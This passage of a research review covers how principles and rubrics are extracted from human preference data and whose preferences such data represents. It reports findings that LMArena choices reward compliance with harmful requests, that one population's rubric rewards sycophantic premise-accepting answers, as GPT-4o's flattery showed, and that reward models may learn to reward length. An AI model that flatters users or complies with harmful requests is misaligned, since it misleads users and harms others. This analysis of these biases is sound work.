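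Most of the disagreement between models would thus appear even if the same model voted twice, and changing the model adds about eight points. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for some of the disagreement. Without it, average agreement on the original principles is about 75%, and DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 80% of votes. Findeis and colleagues also found that a constitution written with GPT-4o worked fairly well when Claude models applied it. Stronger judges may interpret principles more consistently. But two models can agree with each other on what "clear" or "respectful" means and still disagree with the raters.

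### Different lists can fit the same choices

On PRISM, Clifford and colleagues compared a list discovered by DeepSeek v3.1, which predicted 65.7% of the held-out choices, with one discovered by GPT-4o-mini, which predicted 66.0%. Yet the DeepSeek list emphasised personal relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the GPT-4o-mini list favoured inviting the user to elaborate, avoiding repetition and giving practical advice on matters such as cash flow. A developer's impression of what the raters wanted would depend on which list they saw, and they couldn't tell from the accuracy figures which impression was better.

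Measuring each principle separately doesn't show how faithful the whole list is. ICAI+ improved the coverage and accuracy of single principles, but the judge's overall accuracy rose by only one point. A principle can be accurate and still add nothing, because others on the list already predict the same choices. Henneking and Beger compared an extracted list directly with the true one, which they knew for their artificial data. Their LLM judge rated their similarity at 5.0 out of 10, but it gave the true list only 5.8 when comparing it with itself, so the scale was hardly reliable.

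A principle can also predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations. On AlpacaEval's original labels, three of six constitutions contained a principle favouring wordy or redundant answers, though raters probably weren't choosing redundancy on purpose. Finding such a principle is still useful, because a reward model trained on the same choices may learn to reward length.

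Movva and colleagues compared their features with the written explanations some raters gave for their choices in Community Alignment, a preference dataset that also records who made each choice. WIMHF never used these explanations. Across 5,000 pairs, an LLM judge found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features partly capture what raters thought they were doing. Some of the unmatched explanations were too brief to match anything, and people often misreport why they made a choice.

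A list of principles can predict choices reasonably well and still omit the most useful finding in a dataset. On LMArena, the largest effect WIMHF found was that answers refusing the user's request had a win rate 31 points lower at equal length. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answer often supplied unsafe content. None of Inverse Constitutional AI's top ten principles for the same data mentioned this. They were broader, such as addressing the request with creativity and clarity. A developer relying on them wouldn't know that the choices reward compliance with harmful requests. Findeis and colleagues themselves warn against treating a constitution without harmful principles as evidence that the data contains none.

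### Are a few requirements enough?

Xie and colleagues argue that human preferences depend on a small set of criteria. As evidence, they report that Auto-Rubric produced about 60 criteria, grouped under five headings, from only 70 preference pairs. When the small model Qwen3-8B judged answers using these criteria, it scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 78.20%.

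But Qwen3-8B scored 74.37% with no rubric, so the criteria added 6.5 points to a judge that was already good. Constitutions from Inverse Constitutional AI brought it to 79.73%. A human-written prompt from another benchmark, Arena-Hard, brought it to 78.93%, which also beats the trained reward model. A larger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 86.70% without the criteria and 86.90% with them. These results suggest that a capable judge needs little guidance to do well on such benchmarks. Because the judge already applies most of the relevant standards without being given them, the results don't show that what people want is simple.

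RewardBench2 also doesn't test whether the list predicts the choices of the people who supplied the 70 pairs. Xie and colleagues judge whether they have enough criteria by measuring how much a new one adds to the embeddings of the existing ones. This shows when new sentences start to resemble old ones, but similar sentences can set different requirements. A requirement to explain costs and a requirement to explain costs to people who can't pay them may have similar embeddings, yet a poor student might find an answer useful only if it meets the second.

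A bad rubric can make a weaker judge less accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small models write rubrics without any examples of good ones, then used GPT-5 to grade the rubrics from 1 to 5. They tested the effect on 300 difficult pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was 61.0% accurate with no rubric, 74.7% with highly graded rubrics and 49.3% with poorly graded ones. For a judge based on Tulu3-8B, the corresponding figures were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. Rubrics picked at random had little effect on accuracy.

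GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one, so some of the difference between good and poor rubrics comes from the grading itself. Kawabata and Sugawara also used only pairs for which the models had written at least one good and one poor rubric. Still, both judges did about 11 points worse with a poor rubric than with none, which matters to anyone who plans to give a judge an extracted list without testing it.

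Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy, C2, labels rubrics using the recorded choices. A rubric counts as helpful if it moves the judge towards the chosen answer and misleading if it leads the judge to the rejected one. They train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognise misleading ones and judge without them. C2 raised the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 81.3% to 87.8%, but raised the Tulu3-8B judge's only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

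The labels can be no more reliable than the choices they are based on. In the college example, a rubric that required information about financial aid would count as misleading in 80 of the 100 records. A judge trained on these labels would learn to discount that requirement, even though the other 20 students needed it.

### How a filter removes a minority's requirement

The filter in Inverse Constitutional AI treats those 20 students similarly. The following cases are calculations that apply the filter, as Findeis and colleagues published it, to the college example. Nobody has tested them in an experiment.

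The principle favouring financial aid scored -60 in the earlier calculation, so the filter drops it. Its opposite, "prefer the answer that leaves out aid", scores +60 and becomes a rule. Most of the 80 may only have wanted to read about something more relevant to them, but the rule steers the judge away from financial aid for every student, including those who can't afford college without it.

A requirement to include aid if the user says money is tight could serve both groups. To test it, suppose each of the 100 students writes their own prompt and then compares an answer that covers aid with one that doesn't. As before, the 20 students who need aid choose the answer that covers it, and the other 80 choose the one that doesn't.

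If 15 of the 20 mention their finances, the conditional requirement applies to 15% of the pairs, which is above the 10% threshold. It is correct every time, so it scores +15 and the filter keeps it. If only 8 mention their finances, it applies to 8% of the pairs and the filter discards it, even though it is always correct. In either case, some students need aid but don't say so. No condition based on the prompt can help them, because the judge can't see their circumstances.

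A principle that passes the threshold may still not be one of the five in the constitution. A score of +15 per 100 pairs is about what the principle favouring overly long answers received on PRISM, so five broad but mediocre principles could easily outrank a narrow one that is always right.

The executor can also determine whether students get the information they need, even when the written constitution is the same. Suppose the conditional requirement is on the final list, alongside "prefer the answer that leaves out aid" and "prefer the answer that says more about campus life". For the 15 students who mention their finances, the conditional requirement favours A and the other two favour B. A majority vote picks B for all 15 and predicts 80% of the choices overall. A priority rule puts the conditional requirement first because it has the best record. It picks A for all 15 and predicts 95%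 of the choices overall. An LLM judge could pick either answer.

Removing the threshold would let in many bad principles. Clifford and colleagues selected principles by how much each improved a majority vote on the training pairs, and set no minimum coverage for the original principles. In one run on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected principles applied to at most about two of the 520 training pairs. The selected principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs and 59% on new ones. A principle unrelated to the choices has a 1 in 256 chance of being right on eight pairs in a row, so one or two of 400 such principles would be right on all eight by luck.

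But a percentage threshold stays the same however large the dataset is. In a dataset of 10,000 prompts, 8% is 800 pairs. The default filter would discard a requirement that applied to 800 pairs and was right every time, even though that record could not plausibly be due to chance. ICAI+ sets its minimum coverage at 2% or 4%, so the conditional requirement would pass that check. A developer could also set the minimum as a number of pairs, or test whether a principle's record is better than chance.

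Minorities of this size exist in real preference data. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points have a win rate 48 points lower, so a constitution for the whole dataset would probably ask for lists. But this effect varied more between raters than any other that Movva and colleagues measured. The average coefficient was -0.37, with a standard deviation across raters of 0.42. They put the share of raters who prefer paragraphs at 18%, close to what a bell curve with that average and spread would give. A conditional requirement wouldn't help most of these people, because few users state in a prompt how they like their text laid out. A developer would have to learn the preference from each user's earlier choices.

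Rubrics written for a single prompt, as in OpenRubrics, don't have to meet the coverage threshold. When a student who needs financial aid rates the answers to their own question, a requirement to cover aid can therefore be kept however rare it is elsewhere. But if a contractor who has never had to worry about tuition rates the answers instead, the rubric reproduces the contractor's preferences, and the check can't show that the student would have chosen differently.

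## Who supplies the preferences, and whom do they represent?

Requirements extracted from people's choices reproduce those people's preferences, so it matters whom the developer asked. Developers get choices from paid contractors, volunteers on public comparison sites, users of a product, and samples that researchers recruit for variety. Outsiders know much more about some of these groups than others. Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of turning a language model into an assistant. Very few developers who release an open model also release its human preference data and explain how they collected it.

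### Paid contractors

In 2022, OpenAI published a fairly full account of the roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for roughly five percentage points, and the contractors who didn't answer may have differed from those who did. In a similar survey of 21 contractors for an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), respondents were more likely to be White and American.

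OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues asked about cultural groups because they wanted a team that covered many of them but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

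Screening for agreement could remove people who see things differently from the researchers, but limited evidence suggests it didn't make the raters more uniform. Unscreened contractors agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and the two groups ranked the models similarly. Both groups came from the same two suppliers, however, so the comparison can't show how people outside that workforce would have chosen.

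The choices also reflect what OpenAI told the contractors to look for. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of people doing a paid job under particular instructions.

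About four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks.

According to Lambert, a typical data contract costs about $500,000 and runs in several batches, and much of the early work is thrown away while the buyer and supplier settle the instructions. Such contracts often restrict what the buyer can release.

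### Volunteers and product users

Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted from an answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's creators, reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. English accounted for 77% of conversations, Chinese for 5%, and each other language for less than 2%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had attracted millions of participants and over 3 million votes by April 2025. Lambert reports that the site's annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within eight months of when it began selling comparison tests to companies.

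The creators expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, but this can't be confirmed from the voting records. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from the site's public log, covering May 2023 to August 2024. Each record includes the models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt and a scrambled code based on the voter's network address, but not the voter's age, country or occupation. The log has 491,867 different codes, which is only a rough count of people, since a whole office can share an address and one person can vote from several.

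Volunteers may also check answers less carefully than paid experts. The site's creators asked graduate students to judge a sample of the same comparisons, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the volunteers 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The creators attributed most of the gap to volunteers making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

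Users may supply preferences while using a product. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users who respond this way have an advantage over contractors judging someone else's prompt, because they have usually asked the question for a real purpose. But the data covers only people who bother to respond.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also records whether a user found a single answer good enough, and that standard can change. Chen and colleagues followed LMArena votes on the same pairs of models, whose versions stayed fixed. The share of votes calling both answers bad averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose when they compared each voter's earlier and later votes. In 2024, however, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.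 Voters had become harder to satisfy while still ranking the models much as before. LMArena doesn't collect thumbs ratings, so applying this finding to them is an inference. If it holds, a developer who combined ratings from different years could mistake stricter users for worse answers.

### Samples recruited for breadth

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to include people whom earlier datasets had missed. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. For the UK and the US, they recruited 300 people in each country to match census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep numbers similar across world regions, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have dominated. All the participants spoke English, and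 the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

Participants first completed a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. About 16% had never knowingly used a language model. Each person then held six conversations: two on any topic, two on a topic connected with their values, and two on a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so the ratings recorded how strongly they preferred one answer to another. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer because they wanted participants to apply their own standards.

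PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Such links are still rare. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of assistants trained for individual users, returned to PRISM, explaining that few datasets have what such research needs.

Community Alignment, the dataset in which raters explained some of their choices, covers fewer countries than PRISM but in more depth. Meta collected it from 3,603 paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see directly how much people disagree, whereas each prompt in PRISM has only one rater.

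Zhang and colleagues also built a subset of 2,215 raters, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. They avoid calling it "representative", because they didn't match education or region. They use that word for a separate survey of 15,000 people, for which the polling company YouGov matched both.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Share not in English | Information about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
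| InstructGPT | About 40 | 6 to 36 for each of about 33,000 prompts | Under 4% | Anonymous survey of 19 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | Choices not linked to raters |
| LMArena public log, to August 2024 | 491,867 network codes | About 1.8 million | 23% as of January 2024 | Scrambled network code |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | Detailed profile for each rater |
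| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | Choices linked to raters |

The figures for the Anthropic data, PRISM and Community Alignment are Zhang and colleagues' counts. Even the number of raters can be uncertain, as they count 115 for the Anthropic data but *Chatbot Arena* lists 143.

### How raters come to differ from everyone else

A group's share can shrink at several points between being affected by an assistant and appearing in its preference data. Suppose an assistant's college advice affects 1,000 students, 400 of whom need financial aid. Of those 400, 160 use the assistant and 20 rate its answers. Of the 600 who don't need aid, 400 use it and 80 rate its answers. Students who need aid make up 40% of those affected, 29% of users and 20% of raters, although nobody has deliberately excluded them. These invented numbers reproduce the 80-20 split in the college example.

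Some people also rate much more than others. In the LMArena log, the most active 1% of network codes cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models, about 28 times as many per code as the other 99%. This doesn't always distort the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the most active 1%, the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell only from 1.71 points to 1.65. But heavy raters could shift a reward model considerably if they wanted different things from everyone else. PRISM largely avoids the problem by asking everyone for the same number of conversations. A developer with uneven data can instead give every rater the same total weight.

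The people in a pool also affect which questions it contains. In PRISM, women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and people born outside the US asked less about abortion than those born there. These differences shouldn't be exaggerated, because when Kirk and colleagues grouped very similar prompts, the participants behind 84% of the groups were at least as demographically varied as a random draw would produce. Still, a method that writes a rubric for each prompt can't extract a requirement about paying for college if nobody in the pool asks about it.

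Missing languages cause a similar gap, and even when a dataset includes prompts in a language, speakers of that language may not have judged the answers. InstructGPT's contractors generally skipped tasks they lacked the expertise for, but they sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. PRISM's participants from non-English-speaking countries all spoke English and did paid online studies, so they may not be typical of people in those countries. Counts by language also don't show dialects. An all-English dataset could have many choices from speakers of American English and almost none from speakers of Nigerian English.

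Even raters in a carefully recruited sample can only choose among the answers they are shown. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, raters who want a reply about coping with loss to draw on their faith can't express that preference if every candidate answer is secular.

This often happens with the usual method of drawing several answers independently from a model. Across 21 models, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Community Alignment uses this approach for its candidate answers. Movva and colleagues found the effect in the finished datasets, where PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they refuse, while Community Alignment's differ more in content and values.

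Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn such values from PRISM's prompts. They replaced the participants' choices with those of an LLM judge that always favoured one value, as if every rater agreed. When the same judge compared the trained models with their untrained versions, those trained on PRISM's original answers won only about half the time, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. Recruiting more religious participants would therefore have done little to help models learn these values from PRISM unless they also had more varied answers to choose from.

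### What representation could mean

A sample can represent one group well and another badly. A company that wants satisfied customers might aim to represent its users. In the example with 1,000 students, 29% of the raters would then be people who need financial aid. The company would also have to decide whether to count people or prompts, since counting prompts would give more weight to someone who asks fifty questions a day. Either way, the sample would miss anyone who had tried the product and stopped using it.

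A sample could instead represent a country, as the UK and US parts of PRISM do for age, gender and ethnicity. It might still include too few people who need financial aid, because matching the country on those three characteristics doesn't guarantee a match on income. PRISM as a whole doesn't represent any population, since it includes similar numbers of participants from each region regardless of how many people live there. That makes it better for noticing differences between people than for estimating what the average person wants.

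The population affected by an assistant includes people such as a tenant whose landlord used it to write an eviction letter. There is no census of this population to match raters against, and the population changes with what people use the assistant for. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* sets the more modest aim of including members of the groups a model will affect among the raters. This requires each group to be present but doesn't specify how many raters should come from it.

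A developer might also give extra influence to the people with most at stake. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this for text that disproportionately affects a minority group. In the college example, a student who needs aid could miss the chance to attend, while the others would lose a few lines about campus life. To give students who need aid more influence, the developer must judge how much more the answer matters to them, because population counts don't measure this.

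### Reweighting the college example

Surveys commonly correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups with too few members. The weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. If 40% of the affected population needs aid but only 20 of the 100 raters do, the weights are:

students who need aid: 40% / 20% = 2

other students: 60% / 80% = 0.75

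The 20 choices for answer A, which covers financial aid, now count as 40, and the 80 choices for answer B count as 60, so B still wins.

Weighting also makes the result noisier, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (20 × 2² + 80 × 0.75²) = 80

The weighted result is therefore about as reliable as one from 80 raters with equal weights.

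A developer can apply the weights to a reward model by multiplying each pair's loss by the weight of the rater who made the choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, this lowers B's chance of winning from 80% to 60% and its lead in score from 1.39 to 0.41. An assistant that learns to produce the highest-scoring answer would still leave out financial aid. The filter in Inverse Constitutional AI would give the same result, because the net score of the principle "prefer the answer that leaves out aid" would fall from 60 to 20 but remain positive.

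Representation doesn't by itself protect a minority, since a sample with exactly the right proportions would have produced the same 60-40 vote. Even after correcting for their numbers, each student who needs aid would have to count more than 1.5 times as much as each other student for A to win.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar problem in real ratings. They repeatedly drew groups of participants from PRISM's US sample, took the model each group rated highest, and measured how well it suited other people. Small groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider sample rated poorly, and groups of only men chose worse for the population than groups drawn from everyone. But groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose better on average for the population than representative groups of 100, while leaving non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at that average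 would have preferred the all-white groups. The most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, and participants usually saw just four models at once.

Reweighting also requires information that most preference data lacks. In the college example, a survey of age, gender and ethnicity wouldn't show which raters needed aid. Even if that were known, reweighting assumes that the 20 raters who need aid resemble the students who need it but didn't rate anything. Those 20 might know more about financial aid than the others, or have more time to give feedback.

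The fewer people a group has in the sample, the more the result depends on each of them. If only 5 of the 100 raters needed aid, each would need a weight of 8, and the effective sample would fall to about 28. Those five people would account for 40% of the vote, and any careless clicks they made would be weighted just as heavily as their other choices. If none of the 100 needed aid, the developer would have no choices from such students to reweight and would have to find some.

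## Do different groups of people produce different requirements?

If the developer in the college example separated the raters by financial need, the 20 students who need aid would produce a requirement to discuss it, and the other 80 would produce a requirement to leave it out. Researchers have made similar comparisons with real preference data and found that requirements differ between groups. But the groups usually asked different questions and saw different answers, so their requirements could differ even if the people wanted the same things.

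### Ordinary users and policy experts

Sodhi and colleagues compared two populations who had chosen between chatbot answers. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B consists of experts who know more about OpenAI's policies. Each population had a separate reward model trained on its choices, and ARGO then searched for rubrics that reproduced each model's preferences. The table shows a top-scoring rubric for each population and the biases that ARGO found.

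| Issue | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Relevance and usable content, such as code, names or steps | The exact answer requested, at a proportionate length |
| Accuracy | Ranks below concrete content, which is "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" | A central requirement, with penalties for invented details |
| The user's premise | Accept it, in a confident and affirming tone | Avoid validation that doesn't fit the context |
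| Missing information | Guess if the user invites speculation | Ask one targeted question or state the assumptions |
| Unrequested extras | Suggest improvements and options where appropriate | Avoid menus of options and keep extra tips short |
| Refusals | Possible penalty for too much caution | Refuse unsafe requests in under 60 words |

Both rubrics reward following the requested format and penalise long answers when a direct one would do. They conflict most when the assistant is unsure. Suppose a user writes that a virus must be slowing down their laptop and asks how to remove it. An answer that accepts the diagnosis and lists commands to run would probably score well under A's rubric, while B's would favour checking whether there is a virus.

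Sodhi and colleagues warn that A's priorities could teach an assistant to confidently give users what they asked for while inventing details that only closer reading reveals. They also describe A's preferences as mildly sycophantic, rewarding flattery or too much agreement. Training on these preferences could repeat the excessive flattery seen in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Sodhi and colleagues report that A's rubrics consistently rewarded accepting the user's premise, so this feature is unlikely to be an accident of the search. A single rubric per population would have been weak evidence, since very different rubrics can predict the same choices about equally well. It is harder to know whether the people caused the difference, because the two datasets also had different prompts and answers. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect this as well as differences in preference. If the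 experts saw more dangerous requests, for example, their rubric would probably have more rules about refusals whatever their preferences. Some of the experts' choices may also reflect what they knew OpenAI wanted, rather than what they would want as users.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Movva and colleagues found even sharper conflicts when they applied WIMHF to public datasets. The table gives some of the changes in win rate, in percentage points, for answers of equal length. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

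| Dataset | Who chose | Won more often | Won less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (-31), cautious and noncommittal framing (-21) |
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (-14), expressing uncertainty (-14) |
| PRISM | Recruited participants | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (-14), asserting definite opinions (-8) |
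| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Emphasising sustainability (-34) |
| Reddit | Users voting on comments | Definite answers (+8), slang and informal language (+7) | Brief replies without substance (-12) |

A constitution based on LMArena might therefore discourage refusals, while one based on HH-RLHF might require refusing violent or illegal requests.

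WIMHF learns a separate set of features for each dataset, so the effects in the table don't all measure the same thing. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 general features, took 10,000 random pairs of answers from each dataset, and had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of each feature. Preferences still conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped considerably on LMArena but was the most heavily penalised of the 12 features in PRISM. Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and drawbacks, while Community Alignment's raters did not. Preferences were more consistent for direct answers and structured formatting, which tended to win across datasets.

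Jokes do better in the Reddit data than in PRISM, but this may reflect the situations in which people judged them rather than a difference in taste. The Reddit data consists of comments written by people, and a comment counts as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival. Many voters are presumably onlookers who don't need the advice, so they lose nothing when a comment jokes instead. PRISM participants were rating answers in their own conversations, and the researchers had encouraged them to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, on which even someone who upvotes jokes about broken dishwashers might dislike a joke.

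The conflict over refusals is similarly complicated by differences in instructions. HH-RLHF includes choices of the more harmless answer as well as the more helpful one, whereas LMArena visitors pick the answer they like better. The Anthropic raters might have chosen differently without instructions about harm.

### Group constitutions from PRISM

Comparing groups within one dataset removes some of these differences. The PRISM dataset's creators had found that participants born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than other participants did, and that those born in another region ranked Llama-2-7b lower. Findeis and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to look for an explanation in 30 pairs where the first group had preferred Mistral-7b to another model, and 80 where the second group had preferred another model to Llama-2-7b.

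The first group's constitutions emphasised concise answers. The second group's were more varied but often asked for more detailed descriptions. A judge given one group's constitution predicted that group's choices better than a judge without a constitution, but didn't predict the other group's choices well. Findeis and colleagues repeated the procedure six times, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

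Because they had so few pairs, they tested each constitution on the same pairs they had used to write it, which makes it look more accurate than it would on new choices. The selection of pairs is a bigger problem. Mistral-7b won every pair in the first set, so any rule that describes how its answers differ from other models' answers would predict the choices well. If Mistral-7b's answers tended to be shorter, "prefer the more concise answer" would predict them well even if the group cared about something else. People born elsewhere who preferred Mistral-7b might have produced the same constitution.

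The failure to transfer is weak evidence for the same reason. One set consists of comparisons that Mistral-7b won and the other of comparisons that Llama-2-7b lost, so constitutions fitted to them could conflict even if both groups had identical tastes. A fairer comparison would include the pairs in which the first group rejected Mistral-7b, and would check whether participants from other regions chose differently between similar answers.

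Findeis and colleagues present the constitutions only as possible explanations, and they warn that someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice.

### Different people or different questions?

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps, each with its own probability distribution:

P(record) = P(prompt) × P(answers given the prompt) × P(choice given the prompt and answers)

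Only the last step involves the rater's judgment of the answers, and even that can depend on the instructions. The first two steps determine which preferences can be measured, and the last determines which are expressed. Two groups can produce different requirements if any one of these steps differs.

Suppose two groups of 100 students all follow the same rule. They choose the answer that covers financial aid if they mentioned money in the prompt, and the answer about campus life if they didn't. In the first group, 70 students mention money. "Prefer the answer that covers aid" is right 70 times and wrong 30 times, so Inverse Constitutional AI would give it a net score of 40. In the second group, only 20 mention money, so the same principle would score -60. The constitutions derived from the two groups could give opposite instructions even though all 200 students choose the same way. A requirement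 to cover aid if the user mentions money would be right for both groups.

The reverse can happen too, since groups that disagree about financial aid won't produce different requirements if their answers never differ on it.

Answers that raised sustainability had a 34-point penalty in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues point out that the topic was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes. When another wanted help building a first website, the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Movva and colleagues also note that 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so the penalty may not mean that they cared little about the environment.

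Prompting a model for answers with diverse values probably contributed, because the answers could bring in those values when nobody had asked for them. A reward model trained on these choices might then penalise sustainability even in answers to people who want to reduce their carbon emissions.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) controlled for part of this problem while studying sycophancy. They used a language model to find prompts in which users made claims, judge whether each claim was valid, and score how far each answer agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

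Some of this gap reflects the answers people were shown. The two answers were equally agreeable in 69.8% of pairs in Community Alignment, 51.8% in LMArena and 39.6% in HH-RLHF. Without these ties, HH-RLHF and LMArena no longer differ, with people choosing the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both. Community Alignment still differs, at 52%.

The datasets also differ when users make the same kind of claim. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters preferred agreement by 23.4 points on LMArena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters had a 2.3-point preference against agreement. A different mix of valid and invalid claims can't explain this, but different answers or instructions could. LMArena visitors were comparing models, while Anthropic asked the HH-RLHF raters to imagine they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest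 that Community Alignment's focus on values may have led its raters to judge more critically.

A developer who sees different requirements from two groups should check whether their prompts and answers differ before writing a separate rubric for each group. If only the prompts differ, a conditional requirement could serve both groups. If the groups want different things from the same prompt, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow.

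### Showing everyone the same answers

Showing each group the same pairs of answers under the same instructions is the clearest way to isolate the effect of who is judging. Several recent studies come close to this design, but each leaves something out.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the US and UK. They recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each while accounting for the others. Age mattered most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

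Both models in a comparison received the same messages, but each participant chose their own topics. Older people may have ranked Magistral lower because they asked about things it handles less well. Even if the topics had matched, a ranking of models wouldn't show which requirements the age groups disagreed about.

WIMHF's results within Community Alignment are closer to a test of whether groups have different requirements, because the researchers generated answers in the same way for raters in every group. Movva and colleagues checked whether the effect of each feature varied with the rater's country, politics, age, gender or education. The effect of sustainability varied with politics and country, so people's values may matter, even if raters penalize it on average mostly because it is irrelevant. Responses to spiritual reflections in place of practical details also varied with politics,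 and the preference for lists over paragraphs varied with age, gender and education.

These differences were statistically significant after a correction for the number of features tested. But Movva and colleagues report only their significance levels, not their size or direction, and in a dataset this large even a small difference can be significant. Raters also wrote many of their own prompts, so the groups may have asked about different things.

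Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, controlled the content more tightly. They used a shared pool of 1,761 gender-related prompts, each with one answer. Their 1,095 participants in the US and Germany each rated five answers for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, so about three people rated each answer.

Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated the answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the average score.

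All the participants rated answers from the same pool, so different topics probably don't explain the difference in ratings. But the groups would need different requirements only if they ranked some answers differently. If men gave every answer a lower toxicity score than women did, both groups could still rank the answers in the same order. A requirement to avoid toxic language would then predict both groups' choices between answers.

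Members of the same group also disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among men and among women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Separate lists of requirements for women and men would therefore describe many individuals badly, even if the groups' averages differed.

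Zhang and colleagues found similar variation when they asked for choices instead of ratings. Their YouGov survey gave each participant 20 prompts from a shared set of 60, professionally translated for the different countries. For each prompt, participants chose among four answers. The researchers had curated three, two expressing opposing values and one taking a balanced position, and the fourth was a model's default answer.

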